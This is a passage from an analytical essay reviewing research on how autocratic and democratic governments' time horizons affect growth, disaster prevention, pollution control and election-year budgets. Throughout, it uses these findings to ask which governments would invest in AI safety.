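Age is a more direct way to study horizons, because life expectancy falls with age whatever the state of the economy. In *No Country for Old Men*, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau model a dictator who spreads the economy's resources over his reign and may die or lose power at any time. If either risk rises, he has less reason to save, and growth falls. They tested this on dictators from 116 countries, allowing for fixed differences between countries, years and individual dictators. Growth fell as dictators aged, which supports Olson's argument.

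They report that the result holds when they account for tenure. Still, a dictator's age and years in office rise together, so it is hard to separate a shrinking horizon from growing isolation by following one person over time. Either way, a dictator who took power at forty and is now seventy-five has the long record that people associate with far-sighted rule, but he has few years left to plan for and may have few people left who will tell him the truth.

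### Do any autocrats govern for the long term?

Fast growth doesn't show that a government cares about its citizens' future, because Olson's self-interested ruler also wants growth. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple looked for outcomes that a far-sighted and well-meaning ruler would value but a purely selfish one might neglect. They combined six expert ratings from V-Dem, a large dataset on political institutions, into an index of "long-term benevolence".

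The last two columns of the table compare stable democracies with stable autocracies from 1960 to 2019. Each number is the difference between their average ratings, in standard deviations, calculated from Millemaci and Monteforte's figures. Stable democracies have the better average in all six comparisons.

| Rating | What the experts judge | Gap, all countries | Gap, excluding rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|
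| Reasoned justification | Do leaders give public reasons before important policy changes? | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Common good | Do they justify these changes by appealing to the common good? | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | Do they acknowledge and respect opposing arguments? | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Public goods | Does social and infrastructure spending go to public goods or to particular groups? | 1.2 | 1.0 |
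| Education equality | Does everyone get good basic education? | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Health equality | Does everyone get good basic healthcare? | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The index gives the six ratings roughly equal weight and captures the variation they share, about two thirds of the total. To check that it measures something real, Millemaci and Monteforte tested whether it predicts public investment. When a country's score rose by one point, public investment tended to rise by about 0.55% of GDP in the next five-year period.

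They wanted to explain the "autocratic gamble", the fact that growth varies much more among autocracies than among democracies. In their data, the standard deviation of growth is 3.4 points for autocracies and 1.8 for democracies. Hardly any autocracies stand out on the index, though some should if the successful ones owed their growth to unusually benevolent rulers. At any cutoff score, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies reaches it. Singapore, in twentieth place, was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scorers in the 2010s. After adjusting for geography, religion, legal history and similar factors, they find that democracies score between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations higher, depending on the decade.

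Besley and Kudamatsu (2008) had earlier reported that life expectancy and primary school enrolment also varied more among autocracies than among democracies. Millemaci and Monteforte respond that these measures, especially life expectancy, change slowly, so a country's figures may reflect previous governments more than the current one.

A more serious objection is that the first three ratings measure public deliberation. Giving reasons and respecting counterarguments are close to being part of democracy, so democracies naturally do well on them. Millemaci and Monteforte reply that these ratings also vary a good deal among autocracies. They also rebuilt the index from the other three ratings, and democracies still did better at every pass mark.

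The table supports the same conclusion. Among all countries, the gaps in public goods, education and health are at least 1.2 standard deviations, not much smaller than the gaps in deliberation. Without the rich countries, the gaps in these three areas shrink to between 0.8 and 1.1, while the deliberation gaps hardly change. Wealth therefore seems to explain part of the democratic advantage in these areas, but most of it remains.

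The objection succeeds for public investment, which the three-part index no longer predicts. Millemaci and Monteforte suggest that the index leaves out the commitment to careful decisions that the deliberation ratings measured. A sceptic could reply that the index was linked to actual government spending only through the ratings closest to democracy. Today's voters want schools and clinics too, so a government could provide both without looking beyond the next election.

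The index is also a weak test of Olson's theory. His bandit acts out of self-interest, so he would have accepted Millemaci and Monteforte's conclusion that self-interest probably explains the fast-growing autocracies. Their results make it hard to believe that many autocrats govern for the long-term good of their citizens. But they did not compare secure autocrats with insecure ones, so they leave open whether secure autocrats do better.

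### Heirs and parties

Olson's idea that an heir extends a ruler's horizon has some support. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) found faster growth under hereditary leaders, but only where constraints on the leader were weak. This makes sense if an heir partly substitutes for institutions, because a king whom nobody can restrain may restrain himself for his son's sake. An heir would then have less effect on a leader who already answers to a parliament.

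Hereditary leaders are rare, however, making up only 6.4% of leaders by Besley and Reynal-Querol's main definition. Their records also vary widely. Singapore, the highest-scoring autocracy on the benevolence index in the 2010s, had a prime minister whose father had also been prime minister. Syria and Azerbaijan, both among the five lowest scorers, had presidents who had succeeded their fathers, although civil war explains much of Syria's score.

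A ruling party can similarly extend the time horizon, because its younger members expect to be in charge after the leader has gone. It can also protect investors, because a dictator who seizes the property of well-connected people risks trouble if they can organise through a party or legislature. Blattman and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to distinguish two forms of dictatorship. In an institutionalised autocracy, a party, royal family or other body constrains the leader and regulates succession. Under personalist rule, one person or a tiny circle holds power without such a check.

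Under personalist rule, one person holds most of the power, but the regime isn't necessarily more autocratic. The Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao were harsh autocracies with fairly strong institutions. Venezuela under Hugo Chávez was less autocratic, but he held most of the power.

In 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, annual growth averaged 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise be. To get closer to cause and effect, Blattman and colleagues also looked at how income changed when a country switched from one type of regime to another. They controlled for permanent differences between countries, shocks that hit all countries in the same year, and each country's income over the previous four years.

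Institutionalised autocracies never differed significantly from democracies in the main results. Personalist regimes did worse in three of the seven versions, where personalist rule lowered income by about 1% in the first year compared with institutionalised autocracy. Two of those three versions use the same measure of personalism. The six measures that Blattman and colleagues tried agree only weakly, and experts disagree on how to classify Mao. They therefore conclude only that anyone who believes autocracy slows growth should also believe it does so mainly under personalist regimes.

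The regressions that include leader tenure are the most useful for judging Olson's argument. In the main version, adding tenure reduced the personalist penalty only from 0.99% to 0.95%, so personalist regimes don't do worse just because their leaders have served for longer or shorter periods. Who can restrain the leader seems to matter more than tenure.

This is hard to reconcile with Papaioannou and van Zanden's finding that, in their sample, growth declined fastest with years in office in single-party and communist regimes, not in monarchies or under military rule. One possible reason is that a ruling party can exist formally without constraining anyone. Blattman and colleagues note that parties and legislatures under personalist rule often serve mainly to reward and punish elites. Classifying regimes by their formal type would group such a party with one that can remove its leader.

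The estimated effect of personalist rule on private investment depends on how personalist rule is measured. Using an index of how far a leader has consolidated power, Blattman and colleagues find that personalist rule lowers private investment by about 4% and makes riots more likely. Using a count of the branches of government that can veto policy, they find no difference in private investment, but lower school enrolment and higher child mortality under personalist rule. On both measures, citizens of personalist regimes seem to get less of what Olson expected a patient ruler to provide.

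Succession rules help regimes survive even if they do little for growth. *Institutions as Insurance* studies 59 cases in which a leader died in office. In countries with an established way of choosing the next leader, 6.7% of successors later lost power irregularly, for instance in a coup, compared with 44.8% in countries without one. Otherwise similar autocracies grew by about 3.7% a year whether they scored high or low on a broader measure of such institutions.

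The autocrat most likely to be far-sighted is therefore one who is unlikely to leave office soon and whose regime includes others who can restrain him and will still be there after he leaves. Bak and Moon's results support the first condition, and Blattman and colleagues' results give qualified support to the second, but neither team tested the two together. Years in office predict little by themselves, and in young states they are a warning sign. The combination may also be hard to keep, because a leader can become more secure by dismantling the body that restrains him, which moves the regime towards the type with the worse record. Blattman and colleagues say that Xi Jinping in China and Vladimir Putin in Russia have both systematically removed institutional checks.

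Even institutionalised autocracies, the better type, only match democracies. Of the outcomes in these studies, public investment most resembles government spending on the future. Blattman and colleagues estimate that it is about 4% lower in institutionalised autocracies than in democracies, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They also estimate that personalist rule makes no further difference to public investment.

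## Which governments pay to prevent rare disasters?

AI safety is more like disaster prevention than economic growth, because it costs money now and, if it works, nothing happens. A rule requiring stronger buildings raises construction costs immediately and brings no benefit until there is an earthquake, which may come long after the ruler has gone, whereas a new port brings the ruler revenue from the year it opens.

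Suppose a damaging earthquake has a 1% chance of striking in any year. An autocrat with a 4% chance of leaving office each year, one of the more secure in Bak and Moon's sample, has about a one-in-five chance of still being in office when it strikes. For an autocrat with a 14% chance of leaving each year, the figure is about one in fifteen. The more secure ruler is three times as likely to still be in office, but will probably be paying for a benefit that comes after leaving.

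*The Political Economy of Natural Disaster Damage* (Neumayer, Plümper and Barthel, 2012) gives the example of Fudai, a small town on Japan's north-east coast. In the 1960s its elected mayor, Wamura, built a sixteen-metre wall against tsunamis, and critics accused him of wasting public money. In March 2011 the wall protected the town's 3,000 people from waves that washed over the much smaller defences of nearby villages. Wamura had left office in 1987 and died in 1997.

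Private owners have little reason to do better. Earthquake-resistant construction costs at least 10% more, and a buyer can't tell whether a finished building would survive an earthquake, so the builder can't charge extra for safety. Customers who can't inspect an AI system have the same problem. Governments can fix this with rules and inspections, but *Earthquake Mortality and Damage* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2011) points out that governments are tempted to put off the expense in much the same way. Safer buildings win them almost no immediate support, and people who would not have chosen to pay for safety resent being forced to.

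### Earthquake risk and actual earthquakes

Some governments do pay. Death tolls alone are a bad guide to which ones, because Japan has many more strong earthquakes than Spain. Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011), in *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, separate a country's general risk of earthquakes from the particular earthquake that struck. They study deaths between 1960 and 2005, in years when a country had an earthquake of at least magnitude 5. In simplified form, their model is:

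log of expected deaths = a × (strength of this year's earthquake) + b × (its depth) + c × (earthquake propensity) + controls for income, population and political regime

Keefer and colleagues measure a country's earthquake propensity, or general risk, by adding up the strength of its earthquakes above magnitude 6. The model already accounts for this year's earthquake, so c measures how deaths from the same shock differ between countries with different earthquake histories. c is negative, which means an earthquake of a given strength kills fewer people where strong earthquakes are common. It would be about zero if governments and builders never responded to risk.

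The main measure of earthquake propensity uses earthquakes from the same decades as the deaths, so Keefer and colleagues also tried a measure based only on earthquakes between 1900 and 1960. Another problem is that frequent tremors knock down weak buildings and leave sturdier ones standing, even if the government does nothing. That would happen under any regime, so differences in c between regimes are better evidence of political effects than c itself.

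Keefer and colleagues estimated c separately for old and young democracies and for autocracies with strong and weak ruling parties, splitting each type of regime at its median. In the 2010 working paper, also titled *Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention*, old democracies responded to higher risk more than young ones did, and autocracies with highly institutionalised parties responded more than those with weak parties. Corrupt countries responded less than clean ones, and poor countries less than rich ones. The published summary keeps the findings on weak parties, corruption and poverty but omits the one on young democracies, which probably deserves less weight. In related work from 2009, the same researchers estimated that an extra year of competitive elections was associated with about 6% fewer earthquake deaths, and an extra year in the average age of political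 parties with about 2% fewer.

The result for ruling parties fits the weaker growth record of personalist rule. It gives less support to the idea that a single secure ruler will spend money on the future, because a dictator with thirty years ahead of him and no real party would fall into the group that responds less.

China's ruling party is among the most institutionalised in any autocracy, but even a strong party may not control what happens on a building site. Cao (2023), in *Connections and Buildings collapse in the Sichuan Earthquake*, examined 1,065 buildings in the area of China where an earthquake killed almost 90,000 people in 2008. Buildings constructed when county officials came from the same hometown as their supervisors, which Cao treats as a sign of patronage, were 83% more likely to collapse than those built when there was no such connection, most likely because officials enforced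 the building code less strictly. The leaders in Beijing may have wanted safe buildings, but a county official with a friendly supervisor had little to fear from approving an unsafe one.

Financial losses from disasters, like deaths, depend on a country's history. In April 2009 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, did about $2.5 billion of damage. Neumayer and colleagues found that no earthquake of that size or smaller had done more than $586 million of damage in Japan since 1980. Italy and Japan are both rich democracies, so regime type can't explain the gap.

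### What a leader loses when people die

Kahn (2005) studied disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but many fewer deaths. He estimated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

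Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, use selectorate theory to explain the difference between regimes. In this theory, a leader stays in power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the supporters the leader can't do without. In a democracy this coalition is a large part of the population, and the cheapest way to please so many people is to provide public goods. A military ruler may need only a few dozen officers, and it is cheaper to pay them directly, for example by buying an officer a new house if a flood ruins his.

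Researchers compared disasters since 1900 with leaders' time in office and with anti-government protests. In democracies, a disaster alone made little difference to how long a leader stayed in office, but a high death toll brought protests and shortened that time. In autocracies, the number of deaths hardly mattered, but any disaster was dangerous to the leader, because disasters crowd unhappy people together in camps and can weaken the police and army.

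A ruler in that position may want to disperse survivors more than to save them. When Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the ruling generals made no effort to evacuate people beforehand, and within a week the army was forcing survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. China's government undertook a large relief effort after the earthquake in Sichuan, a populous and economically important province, but Quiroz Flores and Smith consider its response to the 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai half-hearted.

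This weakens the theoretical case that a patient autocrat will pay to prevent disasters, which depended on the disaster threatening his regime. If deaths don't endanger the ruler, a measure that only saves lives doesn't help him stay in power, however long he expects to rule.

The data rely partly on what governments report, and Quiroz Flores and Smith warn that some countries report disasters much more fully than others. If autocracies hide more deaths than democracies do, the true gap between them is wider than it appears in the data.

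### Cuba's hurricanes and the Banqiao dam

Cuba is probably the best example of a secure autocracy that invested heavily in prevention. Fidel Castro had been in power for four years when Hurricane Flora killed more than a thousand Cubans in 1963. His government set up a national civil defence system and built reservoirs to hold back floods, and Cuba's storage capacity eventually rose from about 50 million cubic metres to about 9 billion. In 2001 the government evacuated roughly 700,000 people ahead of Hurricane Michelle, which killed five. The six hurricanes that hit Cuba between 1996 and 2002 killed 665 people, 16 of them in Cuba, according to Oxfam America.

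Castro was 37 in 1963 and stayed in power until he was past 80, so the case fits the theory of the patient ruler, but it also fits other explanations. Hurricanes hit Cuba often enough that he could expect to see results within a few years, and everyone had just seen from Flora how much harm doing nothing could cause. Preparedness did not threaten his rule either. The reservoirs also irrigated crops, and the neighbourhood committees that helped with evacuations watched for dissent too.

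China's Banqiao dam, in Henan province, is a much worse case. The government built it in the early 1950s as part of a campaign to control floods on the Huai River. Chen Xing, a hydrologist, warned that the campaign focused too much on storing water and too little on letting floods pass safely. Officials considered him too cautious. On one project they cut the number of sluice gates from the twelve he wanted to five, and he lost his post. In August 1975 a typhoon dropped about a metre of rain in three days, roughly twice what the engineers had planned for, and Banqiao and 61 other dams failed. Officially, about 26,000 people drowned. Estimates that include deaths from the resulting famine and disease go as high as 230,000. The government kept the details secret until 2005.

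Mao Zedong ruled from 1949 to 1976, so he still had many years in power ahead of him when officials overruled Chen in the 1950s. His government spent a lot on prevention, but it favoured dams, which officials could count and show to visitors, and saved money on spare sluice gates, which look wasteful until they are needed. Neumayer and colleagues explain that this can be worse than building nothing, because people trust a dam and put their homes and wealth downstream. When it fails, they lose more than if it had never been built.

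Something similar could happen with AI. A ruler could open a well-funded safety institute and still ignore a researcher who says a system isn't ready. If people put the system in charge of more things because the institute exists, a failure would do more harm.

The two cases differ in who could see the danger. Any Cuban knew about hurricanes, so officials could not have hidden the threat from Castro. At Banqiao, only specialists could judge the risk, and their superiors had reasons not to pass bad news upwards. AI is much more like the dam in this respect. Secrecy after the disaster did further damage, because people living below other dams could not learn from it. When a government hides its accidents, citizens don't get the information that would lead them to demand protection.

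### Pollution and the ruler's share

Congleton (1992) argued that autocrats would regulate pollution less than democracies, partly because an autocrat, who may fall in a coup, tends to have a shorter time horizon than the typical voter. Pollution does its harm gradually, so a ruler with a long horizon will still be there for much of it. Congleton's comparison is with voters, not elected leaders, so it favors democracies only to the extent that voters get what they want.

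His second reason turns Olson's theory upside down. Imagine a country of a million people in which a clean-air law would cost $90 million in lost income, or $90 each, and everyone values the cleaner air at $100. A voter who bears an equal share of the cost gains $10 and supports the law. An autocrat who takes a third of national income loses $30 million and gets one person's worth of clean air. The large stake that makes Olson's ruler build roads makes this one oppose the law, because the cost comes out of income and the benefit doesn't. (If smog made workers ill enough to reduce output, the ruler would share in that loss and the calculation would be closer.)

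The same can be true of AI safety. A delay that costs the economy $90 billion costs this autocrat $30 billion, however long he expects to rule. Protecting his life and his regime may well be enough reason to accept the delay, but his share of the economy gives him a reason to reject it.

Congleton found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to have signed the 1980s agreements to protect the ozone layer. This is useful evidence of how governments respond to a long-term harm, though signing costs much less than complying.

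Xun Cao and Hugh Ward (2015) combine time horizons and coalition size in one theory of environmental public goods such as clean air. They modify selectorate theory so that the effect of a large coalition also depends on how long leaders expect to last and whether the state can carry out its policies. This seems a better way to think about secure autocrats than looking at tenure alone. A leader who expects to rule for thirty years has time to see the air get cleaner, but can still have no reason to clean it up if he answers to a few generals rather than to millions of people.

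### A harm that has never happened

All the earthquake evidence concerns a danger that has occurred before. Plümper and Neumayer say that governments can learn their country's risk from geologists or infer it from past earthquakes. Where the risk is low, voters regard strict building rules as unnecessary, and a government loses support by imposing them. Their example is Spain, a fairly rich democracy with a working state, where few policymakers have thought about earthquakes. Spain isn't prepared for an earthquake that Japan would withstand.

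Loss of control over AI has never happened, so every country is in roughly the position Spain is in with earthquakes. In Keefer and colleagues' model, regimes differ mainly in c, which is multiplied by earthquake propensity. If propensity is zero, so is the product, and old democracies and strong parties lose their advantage in responding to risk. Such governments may be better at providing public goods in general, but the earthquake results are much weaker evidence about how they would respond to a danger that nobody has experienced.

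It is unclear how much a history of disasters increases public support for prevention, even for earthquakes. In surveys across Latin America and the Caribbean, people in countries prone to earthquakes or hurricanes were no more supportive of safer but costlier buildings than people elsewhere, after adjusting for other differences. Expectations about corruption and enforcement did affect their answers. People may reasonably refuse to pay for a safety rule if they think inspectors will sell exemptions from it.

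Without past disasters to learn from, a government has to rely on experts. This gives some advantage to countries where experts can contradict officials in public and keep their jobs, which Chen Xing could not. Smaller AI accidents might also provide a warning, but they might be hard to recognise as one. The seismologist Susan Hough, whom Neumayer and colleagues quote, thinks the small tremors before a great earthquake would probably look like any others.

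Democracies' advantage in saving lives also depends on voters punishing leaders after a disaster. A leader who expects to lose office over a high death toll has a reason to prevent one. This could work for a limited AI disaster, but it can't work for extinction because no voters would be left.

In one respect, autocrats have more reason to act on AI than on earthquakes. A disaster itself threatens an autocrat's survival, but the number of deaths hardly affects it. Governments can only reduce the deaths from an earthquake, whereas they can stop a dangerous AI system from being built or used. A secure autocrat might therefore pay to prevent an AI disaster even though he neglects building codes. He would first have to believe that the disaster could happen and that its danger to him outweighed the AI's usefulness.

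Governments have sometimes acted on a theory before anyone had observed damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned them from most sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, years before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. All four countries were long-established democracies. Spray cans were easier to regulate than refrigeration because cheap substitutes existed, and governments agreed to limit the gases in refrigeration only in 1987, after the hole had appeared.

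## How much do elections shorten a government's view?

The governments that restricted spray-can gases before anyone had seen the damage all faced voters soon afterwards, so elections don't rule out foresight. But elections could still discourage it. A leader may be out of office before a precaution does any good. Voters may not notice a precaution that works, so the leader gets no credit for it. The next government may cancel it, which makes it less worthwhile to start. These problems need different remedies. Longer terms would help a leader who leaves too soon, but they wouldn't make voters more likely to notice a flood wall or stop a rival party from neglecting it.

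### Leaving before the benefit arrives

A prime minister with no term limit who faces an election every four years, with a 60% chance of winning each one, has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of still being in office after ten years and two elections. An autocrat with a 10% annual exit hazard, the average in Bak and Moon's sample, has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. For a secure autocrat with a 4% hazard, the chance is 66%. An American president in a second term has no chance, because of the term limit.

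Countries don't choose term lengths at random, so it is hard to tell whether longer terms make politicians look further ahead. But when Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected the whole lower house at once, and a lottery gave some deputies two-year terms and others four-year terms so that later elections would be staggered. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi (2011) found that deputies with four-year terms worked harder by several measures, including attendance and the number of bills they introduced. A similar lottery in the Argentine Senate in 2001 gave similar results. Dal Bó and Rossi think that legislative work takes years to bring rewards, so legislators with more time left do more of it.

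Rocío Titiunik (2016) studied state senators in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas who drew two-year or four-year terms by lot. Those with two-year terms abstained more often, introduced fewer bills and spent more on campaigning, and they didn't seem more responsive to their constituents. Both studies contradict the old idea that frequent elections make politicians work harder. But they measure effort, and a legislator can work hard on a bill that has no benefits beyond next year.

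Term limits remove both the next election and any future in that office. In two studies, leaders who could not run again performed worse than those who could. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) compared American governors who could run again with equally experienced governors who could not. Under those who could, growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower. In Brazil, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used audits of local governments to show that mayors who could seek re-election misappropriated 27% less money than mayors who could not.

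Environmental spending is closer to disaster prevention. John List and Daniel Sturm (2006) found that it changed when American governors could no longer run for re-election, and that the direction depended on how many voters in the state cared about the environment. Governors seem to follow those voters' wishes while they need their votes, and their own preferences afterwards. A president in a final term may therefore be unusually free to pay for a precaution that voters don't care about or to ignore one that they want.

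### Budgets in election years

William Nordhaus (1975) gave the classic account of how elections distort economic policy. In his model, a government can reduce unemployment for a while, but this raises inflation later. Voters judge the government mostly on recent experience, so it pushes unemployment down before the election and lets it rise afterwards to bring inflation under control.

This trick works only if voters fall for it every time, but Kenneth Rogoff (1990) showed that a budget cycle could arise even if they don't. In his model, leaders know how competent they are before voters do. A competent leader can provide more from the same taxes, and shows this before an election with tax cuts or other benefits that voters notice at once. The leader pays for these by cutting public investment, which voters discover only after the election. Rogoff thought that banning this behaviour could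 do harm, because it helps voters learn how competent their leaders are.

In Brender and Drazen (2005), in *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies*, the test is whether budgets get worse in election years. Their model is, in simplified form:

budget balance = a × (last year's balance) + economic and demographic controls + a constant for each country + c × (1 in an election year, 0 otherwise)

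A negative c means the balance is worse in election years than it would otherwise be. The data cover 68 democracies from 1960 to 2001.

| Countries | Number | c, as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All democracies | 68 | −0.35 |
| New democracies | 36 | −0.87 |
| New democracies, without former communist countries | 26 | −0.68 |
| Old democracies | 32 | −0.11 |

The figure for old democracies is too small to distinguish from zero. Brender and Drazen suggest that voters there have the experience and information to recognise manipulation and punish it, so politicians avoid it. But Brender and Drazen (2007) acknowledge in *Electoral Fiscal Policy in New, Old, and Fragile Democracies* that research weakened this explanation by showing that voters in new democracies don't reward election-year deficits either. Politicians in new democracies may be misjudging their voters.

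Later reviews disagree about whether budgets follow much of an election cycle. Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies. On average, spending rose around elections, revenue fell and the balance worsened, even after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. The effects were small, with an average correlation of −0.11 between elections and the budget balance. Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, examined 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, but much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results showing such manipulation.

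Both reviews conclude that political institutions affect the size of the cycle, which broadly supports the distinction between old and new democracies. The geographical evidence fits that distinction less well, since Philips found that studies of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, tended to report larger spending increases than other studies did.

*Election-induced fiscal policy cycles in emerging market and developing economies* reports that deficits, excluding interest payments, rise by 0.6% of GDP around elections in both democracies and non-democracies. Vote-buying doesn't easily explain the increase in autocracies, since a ruler who can't lose doesn't need to buy votes. Such rulers may be trying to prevent unrest at a time when people are paying attention to politics.

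The deficit is a poor measure of foresight because a government can balance its budget while moving money from laboratories to pension bonuses. The IMF's *Politics and Budgets* (2017) looks at public investment instead. Investment growth peaks about 28 months before an election and then falls by 0.7 percentage points a month. The pattern appears in established democracies such as Italy and the Netherlands as well as in poorer countries. It fits Rogoff's model, but it would also appear if governments started building roads early to open them before polling day. Philips found no consistent electoral effect on capital spending across the studies he reviewed. Elections probably displace some investment, but nobody has shown a large effect in established democracies.

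### Do voters reward prevention?

A leader who stays in office still needs a reason to spend money on disasters that may not happen. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters give leaders that reason. They used data on election results, disaster damage and federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself at different elections, adjusting for national swings.

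Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

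The neglected spending would have saved much more than it cost. A 1% increase in preparedness spending reduced later damage by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion over the three years before an election, so a 1% increase, costing $6.7 million, prevented about $49 million of damage in one such cycle. That is a little over $7 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 per dollar after allowing for later cycles, interest and wear. The estimate is rough, since its standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone, but even the bottom of that range exceeds the cost. These figures are also averages, and the next project would probably save less than the ones already built.

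The relief result has a weakness too, because presidents sent more relief to counties that had already supported them. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for each county's previous vote, but this may not fully solve the problem.

Voters' response to spending depended on who received the money, although the paper's title calls them myopic. Relief paid directly to people, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, won none. The estimate for preparedness money paid to individuals was too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it. Two tests count against short-sightedness as the explanation. Voters did not reward projects that started and finished within one term, as they should have if they were simply crediting the wrong president. Spending in the final year also had a similar effect to spending over three years, but the effects should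 have differed if voters cared only about the recent past. AI safety research is a collective good that pays nobody directly, so on this evidence it would win few votes even if it produced benefits before the next election.

Voters might also have a good reason to withhold support from politicians who spend more on prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't. In it, fully rational voters can be certain that leaders spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and punish anyone who spends more.

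An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that 20 out of 100 leaders take bribes from builders and will build a flood wall whether or not it is needed. The other 80 are honest and build only if a wall is needed, as it is for 16 of them. Voters can see a wall but can't judge whether it was needed. Of the 36 leaders who build, 20 are corrupt, so voters do better to replace a builder with a challenger, who has only a one-in-five chance of being corrupt. Honest leaders foresee this and leave needed walls unbuilt. Corrupt leaders also avoid building, to keep their jobs. Voters then have no reason to remove a leader who has built nothing, although they know that some needed walls are missing.

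Voters could have the same suspicion about AI, because few of them can tell whether a large grant for safety research addresses a real danger or is a favour to the companies that receive it.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do want disaster prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021, and 69% said that government should give prevention priority over relief, while 20% said the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention. The preference remained after people were given counterarguments, and it was still strong in a second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds.

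Each person also rated a governor seeking re-election who had, or had not, raised spending on prevention or relief. Respondents were told that the increase meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

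People may be more generous in surveys than at the polls, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 disaster-preparedness measures that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Nine passed (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums. The sample is small, and supporters may have chosen a good moment for the vote, sometimes just after a disaster.

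The survey and the election results can both be right. Survey respondents knew exactly what the governor had spent, whereas real voters see relief on television and seldom hear about drainage projects. Politicians may make this worse by staying quiet about prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If this explanation is right, the main obstacle is a lack of information, and publicity would help more than longer terms of office.

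The governor experiment also counts against Gailmard and Patty's model, because respondents rewarded the governor for spending that, under the model, should have made them suspicious. But the survey didn't include an opponent accusing the governor of paying off contractors. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project has support from both parties and officials explain why it is needed. Those conditions are hard to meet, and voters in Gailmard and Patty's model can't check whether the spending is wasteful.

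### What the next government can cancel

Suppose a programme costs 2 now and will save 3 in ten years if it survives, and that each of the two elections in between has a 25% chance of producing a government that cancels it. The programme survives both with a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, so its expected benefit falls to about 1.7, which is less than it costs. Even a patient leader who cared only about the public good would have to reduce the expected benefit in this way, as would a young voter.

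Australia's carbon price is a clear case of an election undoing a long-term policy. It took effect in July 2012, the opposition won the 2013 election after promising to abolish it, and Parliament repealed it in July 2014. Firms that had already spent money on cutting emissions lost part of the benefit. However, the power to cancel policies also lets a democracy get rid of precautions that don't work.

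Voters also seem to discount benefits that future governments may not deliver. In a survey experiment on public pensions, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews (2012) found that Americans were less willing to support a policy when its benefits came later, mainly because they doubted the benefits would ever arrive. Plain impatience explained little. Voters who appear to have short time horizons may therefore just distrust future governments.

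Investors react to the same uncertainty. In *Elections Matter*, Arakelyan and Evdokimova (2025) studied 38 emerging economies from 1990 to 2020 and found that private capital inflows fall around elections. The fall was larger and lasted longer when uncertainty continued after the vote, for example because the government had lost and nobody knew its successor's priorities. It was smaller in politically stable countries. Autocracies also face political uncertainty, since Olson thought an absolute ruler could never guarantee an orderly succession, but in a democracy the uncertainty returns on a known date.

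### When democracies pay early

Alan Jacobs's *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) asks why elected governments sometimes accept costs now for benefits that come decades later. Jacobs compared major decisions about public pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Pensions are a good test because a government can either raise contributions early and build up a fund, or leave the bill to later taxpayers. Jacobs concludes that governments invest when three conditions hold:

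- they are safe enough from electoral punishment to impose the cost
- they expect the policy to produce a real gain for society in the long run
- political institutions prevent organised groups from shifting the cost onto somebody else

Canada met these conditions in the 1990s. Actuaries had warned that pension contributions would have to rise from about 6% of covered earnings to about 14% by 2030. The federal government and most provinces agreed to raise them to 9.9% by 2003 and invest the surplus. The governing party faced a divided opposition, and the provinces shared responsibility for the decision, so no single government had to take all the blame.

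Voters' inattention hurts leaders who build flood walls, but it can also help a government impose costs. Jacobs argues that people have little attention to spare for policy, so they may not protest much about a cost if no opponent points it out. Agreement between parties is valuable for this reason, and also because a party that helped write a policy is less likely to repeal it.

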